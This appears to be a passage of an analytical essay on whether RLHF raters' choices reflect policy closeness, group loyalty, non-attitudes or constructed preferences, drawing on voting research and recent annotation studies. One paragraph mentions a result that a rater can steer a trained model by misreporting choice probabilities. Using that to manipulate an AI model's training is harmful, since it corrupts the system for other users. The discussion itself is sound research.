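Caplan's colleagues Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen object that the expressive gain should shrink along with p. They argue that nobody feels like a great person after giving a penny to charity, so nobody should feel like one after casting a vote that changes nothing. Caplan replies by appealing to introspection, which is weak support for such a strong conclusion. Brennan and Lomasky concede in *Democracy and Decision* that a payoff from merely revealing a preference can look contrived, and that they need to give readers a reason to believe in it. *Voting expressively*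 offers one possible reason, that people want to be able to see their own choices as moral.

Even if the expressive gain is real, it may come from expressing a personal conviction rather than group membership. *A mixed-utility theory of vote choice regret* measures the expressive part of a vote by how much more the voter likes one party than the others, and people can like a party for its policies. Brennan and Lomasky's argument shows why p × I hardly matters in a large election, but separate evidence is needed to show that the remaining motive is group loyalty.

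### What one click is worth to a rater

A rater has about as little influence on an AI system as a voter has on an election. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons between A and B, and the old system was equally likely to give either answer. With β = 1, the new system gives A exactly as often as the raters chose it, so changing one click changes that frequency by 1 in 100,000. If having the chatbot always give A instead of B is worth $100 to a rater, the click's effect is worth a tenth of a cent. A penny's worth of satisfaction from backing their own side would be ten times as large. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2 and evenly divided raters, one click moves the frequency by about 5 in 100,000, which is still worth only half a cent.

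In real data, the comparisons cover many different pairs, and some affect the scores more than others. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) presents a method for estimating how much each piece of feedback changes a reward model, but raters don't see such estimates when they choose.

Nobody appears to have published the expressive argument about raters, so applying it to them is an inference from the theory of voting. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) comes closest. It asks whether developers should treat a rater's judgment as a stand-in for their own, as evidence about facts or a population's preferences, or as having authority of its own. None of these options involves a display of loyalty. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses the opposite kind of rater. It cites a result by Kleine Buening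 and colleagues that a rater can steer the trained system by misreporting how likely they are to choose each answer, which only someone who cares about the outcome has a reason to do.

The inference is weaker for paid raters than for voters, because raters' answers can affect their income. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes developers checking raters against answers they have already labeled. If one comparison in 50 is a check, and failing it costs a rater a dollar of future work, then answering as the developer wants is worth an average of two cents per comparison, more than the penny of satisfaction above. Such checks discourage expressive answers by rewarding agreement with the developer, which also differs from reporting one's own preference.

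Raters may also get less out of expressing themselves than voters do. A voter takes part in a public event and can tell friends about it, while a rater judges anonymous text that nobody will ask about. If both the practical and the expressive gains are tiny, the rater may skip the effort of reading carefully and pick whatever looks fine at a glance. The argument doesn't apply to a user who picks one of two answers in a live chat and continues from it, because that choice determines what the user reads next.

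### Dividing utility between policy and identity

Closeness and loyalty could both influence the same choice. Jenke and Huettel (2020), in *Voter Preferences Reflect a Competition Between Policy and Identity*, tested a formula of theirs that combines them. The utility that a voter gets from voting for a candidate is

U = δ × Σ W(1 − |P − Q|) + (1 − δ) × Σ W(I′ − I).

The first sum runs over issues. P is the voter's position, Q is the candidate's, and W is the weight of the issue, so this part is an ordinary spatial model. The second sum runs over the voter's identities, such as being a woman or feeling close to the military, each with its own weight. I and I′ are the strength of an identity before and after voting, so I′ − I measures how much voting for this candidate reinforces it. δ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the relative weight of policy and identity.

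Suppose a voter has one issue and one identity, each with a weight of 1. The first candidate scores 0.8 for closeness and 0.1 for identity, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.6. If δ is 0.8, the first candidate wins by 0.66 to 0.52. If δ is 0.4, the second wins by 0.56 to 0.38. A campaign that gets this voter to think more about identity can change the vote without changing anyone's position.

Just before the 2016 presidential election and the 2018 Senate elections, Jenke and Huettel surveyed likely voters recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents rated the candidates from 0 to 100, and the analysis used each person's rating of the candidate they planned to vote for. For each issue they considered very important, respondents placed themselves and the candidate on a seven-point scale. For each social group they felt very close to, they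 said whether voting for the candidate would make them feel more or less like a member.

| Result | 2016 (N = 852) | 2018 (N = 608) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy closeness | 5.92 | 5.18 |
| Identity reinforcement | 4.17 | 2.44 |
| Policy × identity | −1.88 | −2.17 |
| Explained variance without identity terms | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Explained variance, full model | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The first two rows show how many points the rating rises when one measure goes up by one standard deviation and the other is at its average. The full model also accounts for how partisan the respondent is and how many members of their groups support the candidate. The negative numbers in the third row mean that policy closeness matters less to people whose vote reinforces their identity more. For those with the strongest reinforcement, Jenke and Huettel could not distinguish policy's effect from zero, and they conclude that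 policy played no role in these people's ratings.

That conclusion goes further than the data. Failing to distinguish an effect from zero doesn't show that it is zero, especially at the far end of a scale. On the usual reading of such coefficients, the effect of policy in 2016 was still about 4 points for someone one standard deviation above average on identity reinforcement, and would reach zero only at about three standard deviations above. Adding the interaction also improves the predictions very little. Explained variance rises to 0.28 and 0.35 with the identity measures and, to two decimals, stays there when the interaction is added.

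The cap on the rating scale could produce the same pattern. Someone who already rates a candidate at 95 because the candidate feels like one of their own has little room to raise that rating if they also agree on taxes. Policy would then seem to matter less even if the effects of identity and policy simply added together.

The surveys are also correlational, and all the main measures are self-reported. Adoring a candidate may lead people to say that voting for that candidate would make them feel more like a member of their group. It may also lead them to place the candidate close to themselves without knowing the candidate's positions, which would exaggerate the role of policy. The analysis used only ratings of candidates whom respondents already preferred, so the results concern enthusiasm and don't show anyone choosing a candidate whose policies they liked less. The results make it plausible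 that identity influences support in addition to policy closeness, but they are weak evidence that identity replaces policy closeness.

### Identity as part of utility

Jenke and Huettel's formula still gives every option a utility, even when δ is 0. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton had already added identity to utility functions in 2000, by letting people gain or lose utility according to how well their behavior fits their social category. A simple version for a rater is

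u(A) = v(A) + k × g × s(A).

Here v(A) is the value of the answer's content, and s(A) measures how left-wing (positive) or right-wing (negative) its wording sounds. The rater's side, g, is +1 for the left and −1 for the right, and k measures how much the rater cares about siding with their group. Suppose A and B have equally good content, s is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and k is 1. Under the logistic formula, a left-wing rater picks A 73% of the time and a right-wing rater 27%.

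Each of these raters scores every answer consistently, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to either one alone would describe that rater well. It is wrong to assume, though, that the score depends only on content or that everyone shares it. Achen and Bartels would accept this, since they write in *Democracy for Realists* that they object only to the idea that citizens start from policy preferences rather than group attachments, and not to rational choice itself.

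Even a score based only on content can describe Maria, who sincerely adopted her party's view on immigration, because the party shaped v(A) itself. The score will stay accurate until the party changes its position, and then a reward model trained on her old clicks will be out of date.

The formula for u(A) has the same structure as the spatial model's score, with one part that all raters share and one that varies from person to person. Eldagla and colleagues found that including such personal parts did not improve predictions of people's choices between AI answers. This is evidence against both strong group loyalty and fixed positions in that feedback, unless their embeddings lost the wording that signals which side an answer takes.

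## The case that many answers record no settled preference

If either the spatial or the identity account is right, a rater who picks answer A on immigration today should pick it again next month. Maria would do so because her own position hasn't changed, or because her party's hasn't. Other researchers suspect that many answers don't reflect anything so lasting. If they are right, that would help explain why Eldagla and colleagues gained nothing by fitting a personal preference to each rater.

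The strong form of this doubt is that many answers are non-attitudes, given effectively at random by people who hold no opinion on the question. The milder form is that people construct their preferences while answering. They have real reasons for these preferences, but might have thought of other reasons on another day.

### Coin flips in repeated interviews

Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had guessed. He estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times, based on their voting records rather than repeated interviews.

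Answers from the first interview predicted those in the third about as well as answers from the second did. If people had been changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further from the original ones over time. Converse concluded that the public splits into a hard core with fixed opinions and a remainder who answer at random. This model fit almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power, on which less than 20% of the public belonged to the hard core. The fit was poorer for the other questions, where Converse suspected that a few people really had changed their minds.

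If a share s of the public has a firm opinion and everyone else picks one of two sides at random, the share that repeats its answer is s + (1 − s)/2. On a typical question 13 in 20 people repeat their answer, so s is 0.30 and the other 70% would be guessing. That is far more than the 6.5% whom Fowler and colleagues classed as inattentive, but the two figures are compatible because a person can guess about housing and still have firm views on race.

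The 70% figure assumes that each person either has a firm view or guesses. Suppose instead that each person leans toward one answer and gives it 80% of the time. Each person then repeats their answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A public in which 36% have firm views and 64% guess would have the same repeat rate, 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

| Public | Same answer in two interviews | In three | In four |
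|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans 80 to 20 | 68% | 52% | 41% |
| 36% firm, 64% guessing | 68% | 52% | 44% |

With three interviews, both explanations give the same result, and with a fourth they differ by only three percentage points. Converse's panel is strong evidence that a single answer is an unreliable guide to what a person thinks, but much weaker evidence that most people have no opinion.

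Party identification was far more stable in these interviews than any opinion on policy. Converse found this ironic, since a party is supposed to be a means to the policies people want. Opinions on the treatment of Black Americans were also more stable than opinions on foreign aid. A rater may therefore identify consistently with a party without having a settled view on immigration.

### Answers sampled from competing reasons

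Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe a teacher who told an interviewer that the government should spend more because the country faced an educational crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention the crisis. The teacher showed no sign of doubt either time. Such reversals are common. In 1980, only 45% to 55% of Americans gave the same answer in January and June to questions about relations with Russia and about government services, although about 30% would have done so by chance.

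Zaller and Feldman explain this with three assumptions. Most people have reasons, called considerations, for both sides of most issues. Which considerations come to mind is partly random, but those a person has thought about recently are more likely to do so. The person then answers by averaging the ones that came to mind.

Suppose 80% of Tom's considerations favor less immigration. If he answers with the first one that occurs to him, he takes the restrictive side 80% of the time, like everyone in the top row of the table. If he weighs three, he takes that side whenever at least two of them favor it, with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. The chance that he repeats his answer in a second interview rises from 68% to 81%. This fits later findings, which Zaller and Feldman cite, that politically informed people give more stable answers.

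To look for these conflicting reasons, they used a 1987 survey that asked people what was going through their minds. Right after answering a policy question, 36% to 48% of respondents voiced mixed feelings or gave reasons on both sides. When interviewers had people discuss the question before answering, about 75% did. Among people who explained their answers afterward, 87% to 96% of those whose remarks across two interviews all favored one side gave the same answer both times. Of those whose remarks were evenly split, 50% to 59% did, though there were only 7 to 11 such people per question. Conflicting remarks within a single interview hardly predicted who would change their answer. Like the teacher, people tended to see one side in May and the other in June.

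The best evidence against pure guessing is that the order of questions changes people's answers. During the Cold War, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The earlier question gave people a reason to consider fairness, which would not affect a random guess. In experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, which Zaller and Feldman cite, earlier questions moved the answers of people with mixed feelings on an issue they cared about by 19 percentage points on average, but didn't move other people's answers.

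Group loyalty can be one of these considerations too. Roman Catholics gave answers closer to church doctrine, for example on birth control, when researchers had just reminded them of their religion. A committed partisan should give the group's answer without a reminder, while an ambivalent person should give it mainly when something brings the group to mind.

If people answer from too few considerations, having them stop and discuss an issue before answering should make their answers more consistent, but this prediction failed. The least politically aware became less consistent. Their answers on job guarantees correlated at 0.45 between interviews with the discussion, against 0.68 without it. Zaller and Feldman point to a flaw in the design. Only the version without the discussion gave people an easy way to say they had no interest in the issue, which removed many of the least stable answers.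 But they also cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which explaining an attitude made people's reports of it less reliable. Perhaps the reasons people find easiest to put into words aren't the ones that usually influence their answers.

Other tests had mixed results. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that presenting an issue differently changed support in two of four policy areas. Zaller later conceded in an essay that the book which grew out of this work had left out some attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of issue publics, the minorities who care intensely about one subject.

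### Preferences that depend on the method

Psychologists reached a similar conclusion, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace to Paul Slovic's work on the construction of preference. That work holds that people don't carry a complete ranking of options in their heads. The main evidence is the preference reversal, documented by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher number on the one they turned down.

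Suppose one lottery ticket has a 90% chance of winning $10 and another has a 15% chance of winning $70. A person offered a choice between them takes the safer ticket, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each, they say $8 for the safer ticket and $12 for the long shot. If both prices are honest, the person values the long shot more and should have chosen it. No single utility for each ticket can produce both results. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price in dollars draws attention to the prize, which is also in dollars.

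The same could happen with AI answers. Suppose a rater would give answer A 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and answer B 6 for accuracy and 8 for warmth. If accuracy gets 70% of the weight when the rater compares the answers side by side, A wins by 7.5 to 6.6. But if accuracy gets only 40% when the rater scores each answer alone, B wins by 7.2 to 6.0. A developer would therefore train the system toward A using comparisons but toward B using ratings. Repeating either task wouldn't reveal the problem, since the rater could be consistent at both.

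Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on some constructed preferences, such as the weak preference of a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts. Treating the variation as a weak preference is Thurstone's reading of noise inside a single person. They object to extending this reading to raters who have no preference at all, or to variation that follows something a reward model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first.

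### The measurement-error reply

In 1975, Christopher Achen gave a more charitable explanation of unstable survey answers. As Zaller and Feldman describe it, people's true attitudes hardly change, but survey questions are vague and people struggle to translate their attitudes into the available answers. Someone who wants a little less immigration may say "decreased" one year and "kept the same" the next without changing their mind.

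If that is right, averaging many questions should reveal the attitude, because one question pushes a person's answer too far in one direction and the next pushes it in the other. Let v be the variance of true attitudes across people and e the variance of the error on one question. If true attitudes stay put and errors are independent, the correlation between the averages of k questions in two interviews is

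v / (v + e/k).

If v = 1 and e = 1.5, answers to a single question have a correlation of 0.40 with answers to the same question two years later, which makes it look as if the public has no firm opinions. The correlation rises to 0.77 for an average of five questions and 0.93 for an average of 20, because averaging reduces the error even though people's attitudes are no firmer.

In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged answers to many questions from real surveys within broad areas, such as government involvement in the economy or moral issues. They report that stability rose steadily with the number of questions and could approach that of party identification, the most stable measure in Converse's data. The averages also predicted presidential votes much better than single questions did, again approaching party identification. *Static Stability and Evolving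 Constraint* uses a different statistical method and also finds surprisingly stable preferences across many policy areas in surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s.

These results are a serious problem for the claim that most people have no political attitudes, because averaging coin flips doesn't produce anything stable. They are less of a problem for Zaller and Feldman, whose model also predicts a stable average. Tom's answers vary, but over the long run 80% of them are restrictive. Zaller and Feldman object that Achen's account attributes half or more of the variation in typical answers to error, and that nobody has explained what this error is. They think it comes from which reasons happen to come to mind.

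### What averaging leaves in place

A person's average answer across many questions can be stable even if they have no view on a particular one. Tom's average over 20 immigration questions may barely move for years even if he has never thought about visas for seasonal farm workers. But a reward model has to rank two specific answers about those visas, and Tom's general leaning on immigration may not determine which is better.

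Averaging also reduces only independent errors. Suppose a third of the error in the example above comes from the respondent's mood or that week's news, which affects every answer in one interview but differs in the next. The correlation then cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many questions the interviewer asks.

Asking more people doesn't help either if something pushes them all in the same direction. With a million respondents, the survey on communist reporters would still have two answers, 37% and 73%, depending on the question before it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this to raters who work under stress. Suppose a rested rater picks the more soothing of two answers 50% of the time and a strained one picks it 60% of the time. If strained raters do 70% of the work, the soothing answer wins 57% of comparisons, and collecting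 more data only makes the estimate of that 57% more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no new data from raters.

Besides adding error, vague instructions can lead raters to judge different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, but averaging their scores gives a precise measure of a mixture of the two qualities, which neither rater had in mind.

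One point in favor of ordinary reward modeling is that fitting a network in effect averages raters' judgments, so one rater's momentary whims should largely cancel out in the shared score. But those whims remain for an individual rater who has judged only a few answers on a topic.

### Ghafouri's evidence from AI raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether raters' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They searched two existing data sets for cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, participants scored AI answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were. The researchers used a program to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM,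 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the PRISM figure, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to different answers, as raters are supposed to do. In a robustness check in the same paper, 55% of 43,933 similar PRISM pairs were inconsistent. That check also selects pairs by the similarity of their prompts, so it presumably includes many more pairs of different answers.

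For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and AI model were all the same, and sorted them into four response types.

| Response type | What lies behind the scores | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
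| Measurement artifact | A misread task or careless scoring | A reply that just repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real opinion, though not yet settled in this case | A reply agreeing with a user's criticism of people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, fixing the tasks that produce artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

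The researchers sorted the cases by their own judgment of what people could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But a rater who gives a greeting 10 and later 100 may know that it is a good greeting and not know what the number is for. The inconsistency would then come from a vague question, as Achen argued. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so we can't tell from these 44 how often raters score the same answer consistently. Only 4 of the 44 concerned ethics or politics, so this part of the study provides very little evidence about answers on immigration.

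PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with seven pairs of prompts, three of which one researcher judged equivalent. On those three, 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But raters scored the first version 15 points higher on average, so many may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't. Large differences were least common, at 5%, for the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but both versions averaged 6 points, which left little room for the scores to differ.

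### Whether inconsistent raters distort the result

The study's most practical claim is that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That figure uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated or equivalent prompts. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it is

variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many randomly chosen scores by the same rater.

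A value near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the rater's scores vary, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most raters' values averaged below 1, so their judgments had more structure than chance would produce.

The measure can make careful grading look like inconsistency. A strict rater who gives 100 to every request about weapons and 0 to every harmless one has a variance of 0 within the weapons theme, and so looks perfectly consistent. Another rater might score five weapons requests at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to how dangerous they are. If this rater's other scores are just as spread out, the ratio is about 1, even if the rater would give the same scores again next year.

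This could produce the pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as bias. More consistent raters gave higher harm scores (the correlation between inconsistency and harm scores was −0.65), and the more consistent half scored requests 13.2 points higher than the other half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half as much, or 6.6 points. Scores near the ceiling have little room to vary, so strict raters may look consistent for that reason alone.

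To find the flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and checked whether a majority scored each prompt above 50. An appendix reports that, compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the consistent half judged them and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. So the makeup of a small panel matters. But a flipped verdict isn't necessarily a better one, and removing lenient raters would also flip verdicts, however consistent those raters were.

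Demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency among 97 raters. About half of the remaining variance lay between themes and only about a tenth between raters. This fits the idea that people have firm views on some subjects and not on others, and it means that developers can't solve the problem by screening out a certain kind of person. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't retrain a reward model on the filtered data, and they say whether that would help is an open question.

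### How often raters repeat themselves

Three other recent studies had people judge exactly the same pair again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24, and the average change was at most a third of a point. The sample is tiny and the raters judged similarity rather than preference, but the results suggest that people can be quite steady when they know what they are supposed to judge.

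Moral choices vary more. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who answered the same comparison six times by flipping a coin would do so about 34% of the time, not 50%, because whichever patient they chose more often counts as their usual choice. The 20% rate is therefore more than half the rate expected from guessing. The true rate may be higher, since about two thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions.

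People switched more often on hard choices, meaning those where the two patients' scores were close in a model fitted to the person's other choices. This is consistent with stable preferences, because under the Bradley–Terry formula a person with a fixed score gap of 3 picks the higher-scoring patient 95% of the time, and one with a gap of 0.5 only 62% of the time. But some people also seemed to change how much weight they gave to different facts about the patients. For those who were unstable in both ways, a model trained on their own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable people, and in most tests its predictions got worse over time.

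Other participants relied more and more on whatever they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues can't tell from the choices whether these participants were getting tired or working out what they really believed. A developer should ignore the later choices in the first case and prefer them in the second.

The closest test to ordinary reward-model data comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI systems should use what they remember about a user. Ten participants returned after three days to compare the same pairs of answers without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect that rate if everyone had an 80% chance of choosing one answer over the other each time, but also if 36% of people had firm preferences and the rest guessed. Choices that raters had marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent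 that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better". Raters therefore seem to have some idea of which of their preferences are weak, although Zaller and Feldman's respondents mostly did not notice their own conflicts.

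## Do judgments follow the content or the group label?

The most direct way to test whether people judge a policy by its closeness to their own position or by group loyalty is to keep the text the same and change the group attached to it. If closeness matters, the sponsor shouldn't affect people's support once they know the policy's contents. If loyalty matters, their support should follow the sponsor. Under the constructed-preference account, changing the sponsor should mostly sway people with mixed feelings. Political scientists have run these party-cue experiments for over twenty years, with results ranging from complete reversals of opinion to shifts of a few percentage points.

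### Welfare policies with the wrong sponsor

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave American students a made-up newspaper report about a welfare program. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance and $2,000 in food stamps. The stringent version paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half, with no food stamps. The students had all said beforehand that they felt strongly about welfare. Some of them read only about the program. Others also read that Republicans supported the generous version, or that Democrats supported the stringent one.

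| Average support, from 1 to 7 | No sponsor | Unexpected sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous program | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans) |
| Liberals, stringent program | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats) |
| Conservatives, generous program | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans) |
| Conservatives, stringent program | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats) |

Both groups preferred the program that suited their ideology when no sponsor was named, but switched to the other program when the unexpected sponsors were added. The conservatives saw slightly less extreme amounts and rated the two programs side by side, so their experiment is the closest to a rater's comparison of two answers. They rated the stringent program 1.71 points higher than the other without sponsors and 1.43 points lower with them.

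Conservative students in both conditions said they had read the reports carefully, and they remembered about ten details each. They also rated party lawmakers' views as one of the least important reasons for their opinions. Students who had seen a sponsor did not rate those views as clearly more influential than students who hadn't seen one did. If raters resemble these students, asking them why they chose an answer won't reveal whether a group cue influenced them.

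Each average in the table comes from only about 14 students, and the liberals' reports also quoted politicians arguing for and against the program. To isolate the sponsor's effect, Cohen ran another version in which 29 liberals were told only what percentage of each party was in favor. Learning that Democrats opposed the generous program lowered support from 5.20 to 4.07. This large drop still left the average at the neutral middle of the scale, so some of the hostility in the main experiment may have come from the quoted arguments.

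Content also mattered more than Cohen's summary suggests. In the first experiment, which paired each party with each program, liberals rated a Republican-backed program 3.75 when it was generous and 2.55 when it was stringent. Conservatives also preferred the generous version when Republicans backed it, rating it 6.13 and the stringent one 4.86. Closeness to their own views doesn't explain the conservatives' ratings. Cohen suggests that people may trust a party more when it goes against its usual bias.

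### A president on both sides of an issue

During the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump took conflicting positions on issues including immigration, guns and the minimum wage, so the researchers Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could truthfully attribute either a liberal or a conservative position to him. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, their 2019 study randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups. One group answered policy questions that didn't mention Trump, another read a liberal statement of his with each question, and the third read a conservative one.

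When people learned Trump's position on an issue, many moved toward it. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew less about politics moved most, even when the position was liberal. If conservatives judged policies by their distance from their own position on a left–right line, learning that Trump wanted a higher minimum wage would give them no reason to want one too.

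In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) repeated the experiment with 978 people and 20 issues. Several weeks earlier, they had asked the same people how much they cared about each issue. They scored support for the liberal policy from −1 (oppose) to 1 (support), with 0 for "don't know". Among Republicans who cared very much about an issue, a liberal statement from Trump raised the average score by 0.22, as if 11 in 100 people had switched from opposition to support. Among those who didn't care at all, it raised the average by 0.32, as if 16 in 100 had switched.

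Caring about an issue therefore seems to make Republicans somewhat less likely to follow Trump to the liberal side, but the two estimates' margins of error overlap, and respondents said they didn't care at all about an issue only 3% of the time. The pattern reversed when Trump took the conservative side. Republicans who cared very much moved 0.18 in his direction, while those who didn't care at all moved 0.06, which could be chance. People with strong opinions may follow their leader readily as long as the leader takes the party's usual side.

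These shifts cover 3% to 16% of the scale. In Cohen's experiment, conservatives' support for the generous program rose by a third of the scale when Republicans backed it. Barber and Pope's figures probably describe ordinary people better, because they come from a much larger sample and cover many more issues. The researchers also admit they can't distinguish loyalty to Trump from loyalty to the Republican Party.

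### Arguments that contradict the leader

A person can follow a leader and still take in arguments against the leader's position. In *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether loyalty to a leader keeps people from being persuaded by such arguments. They used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some participants that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view.

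Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that an argument for a policy persuaded partisans about as well when they also learned that their party's leader opposed the policy, though the leader's position often moved people more than the argument did. Suppose 50% of a party's supporters favor a policy, an argument for it raises support to 55%, and learning that their leader opposes it lowers support to 43%. Among people who get both, support should be about 48% if they treat the two as separate pieces of information, but 43% if loyalty blocks the argument. The study's results fit the first pattern across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly reproduced the finding in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and it held up under additional checks.

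This result matches the earlier identity formula, which adds the effects of content and group loyalty. It also counts against Jenke and Huettel's claim that identity can crowd out policy, because Tappin, Berinsky and Rand controlled both the argument and the cue. But in real politics, partisan media usually also give reasons for the leader's position, and the experiment left those reasons out.

Other recent experiments also find that people respond to content. *The Scope of Partisan Influence on Policy Opinion* tested proposals that went against what a party's supporters initially wanted. Endorsements from their own politicians raised support modestly, but the distance between the proposal and the supporters' views mattered more. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, a 2025 experiment on climate policy, the share of Democrats choosing a combined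 policy rose from 62% to 65% when the source was from their own party, and Republicans' choices hardly changed. A label can also backfire. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that partisan endorsers often reduced people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine, while nonpartisan information often increased it.

Most of these effects may not last. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* points out that researchers usually measure opinions in the same survey as the cue, and often on the same page. This seriously limits what such studies can show about how parties shape public opinion over years. It matters less for predicting raters' choices, which they also make within minutes of reading the answers.

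### What a label tells the reader about content

Even a large and lasting cue effect would not prove that people are following group loyalty, because a party label also carries information about policy. Few people know what a "comprehensive immigration reform bill" contains. Learning that Democrats wrote it lets them make a reasonable guess, and someone who cares only about policy should use that guess.

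The spatial model can include this with one more line. Let t be the position that the text alone suggests, ℓ the usual position of the party on the label, and w the weight the reader gives to the label, between 0 and 1. The reader's estimate of the position is then

(1 − w)t + wℓ.

Suppose Maria, whose ideal point is 1, reads a vague answer that seems to sit at 0. Democrats usually sit at 1.2 and Republicans at −1.2. If the text is so vague that she gives the party label a weight w of 0.5, she places the answer at 0.6 when it has a Democratic label and at −0.6 when it has a Republican one. When the alternative is an answer she places at 0, she picks the labeled answer 70% of the time if the label is Democratic and 17% if it is Republican. Her choices follow the label closely even though she has no loyalty to either party in this example.

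If the answer gives exact numbers and Maria lowers w to 0.1, the same labels produce rates of 56% and 44%. So if people use labels as information, a detailed text should weaken the label's effect. Loyalty gives no reason to expect this, because a more precise text doesn't change which side Maria is on.

In two large experiments, Tappin and McKay (2026, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*) found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. The result favors the information explanation, and it suggests that Cohen's readers could have read carefully and still relied on the sponsor. It isn't decisive, because policy details can reveal which party a proposal belongs to. They can also give people stronger reasons for or against it, so that the same loyalty changes fewer choices.

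Cohen's welfare programs listed dollar amounts and time limits, so people with spatial preferences should have had little need to know the sponsor, though even a detailed description leaves gaps. In another experiment, Cohen asked 49 liberal students about a job-training program for welfare recipients. Average support was 4.97 when the report didn't mention the parties' positions and 3.67 when it added that Democrats opposed the program and Republicans supported it. Students who knew of the Democrats' opposition were more likely to assume that the program offered menial work or low pay, and less likely to mention good wages or useful training. They also rated the program as more conservative (5.00 versus 3.80 on a seven-point scale).

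Cohen estimates that almost half of the sponsor's effect on students' opinions came from a change in how positive or negative their thoughts were. The students seem to have judged a different program from the one they would have imagined without the sponsor. The party labels that Sabin-Miller and colleagues used had no such effect, but those labels only confirmed what the wording already suggested.

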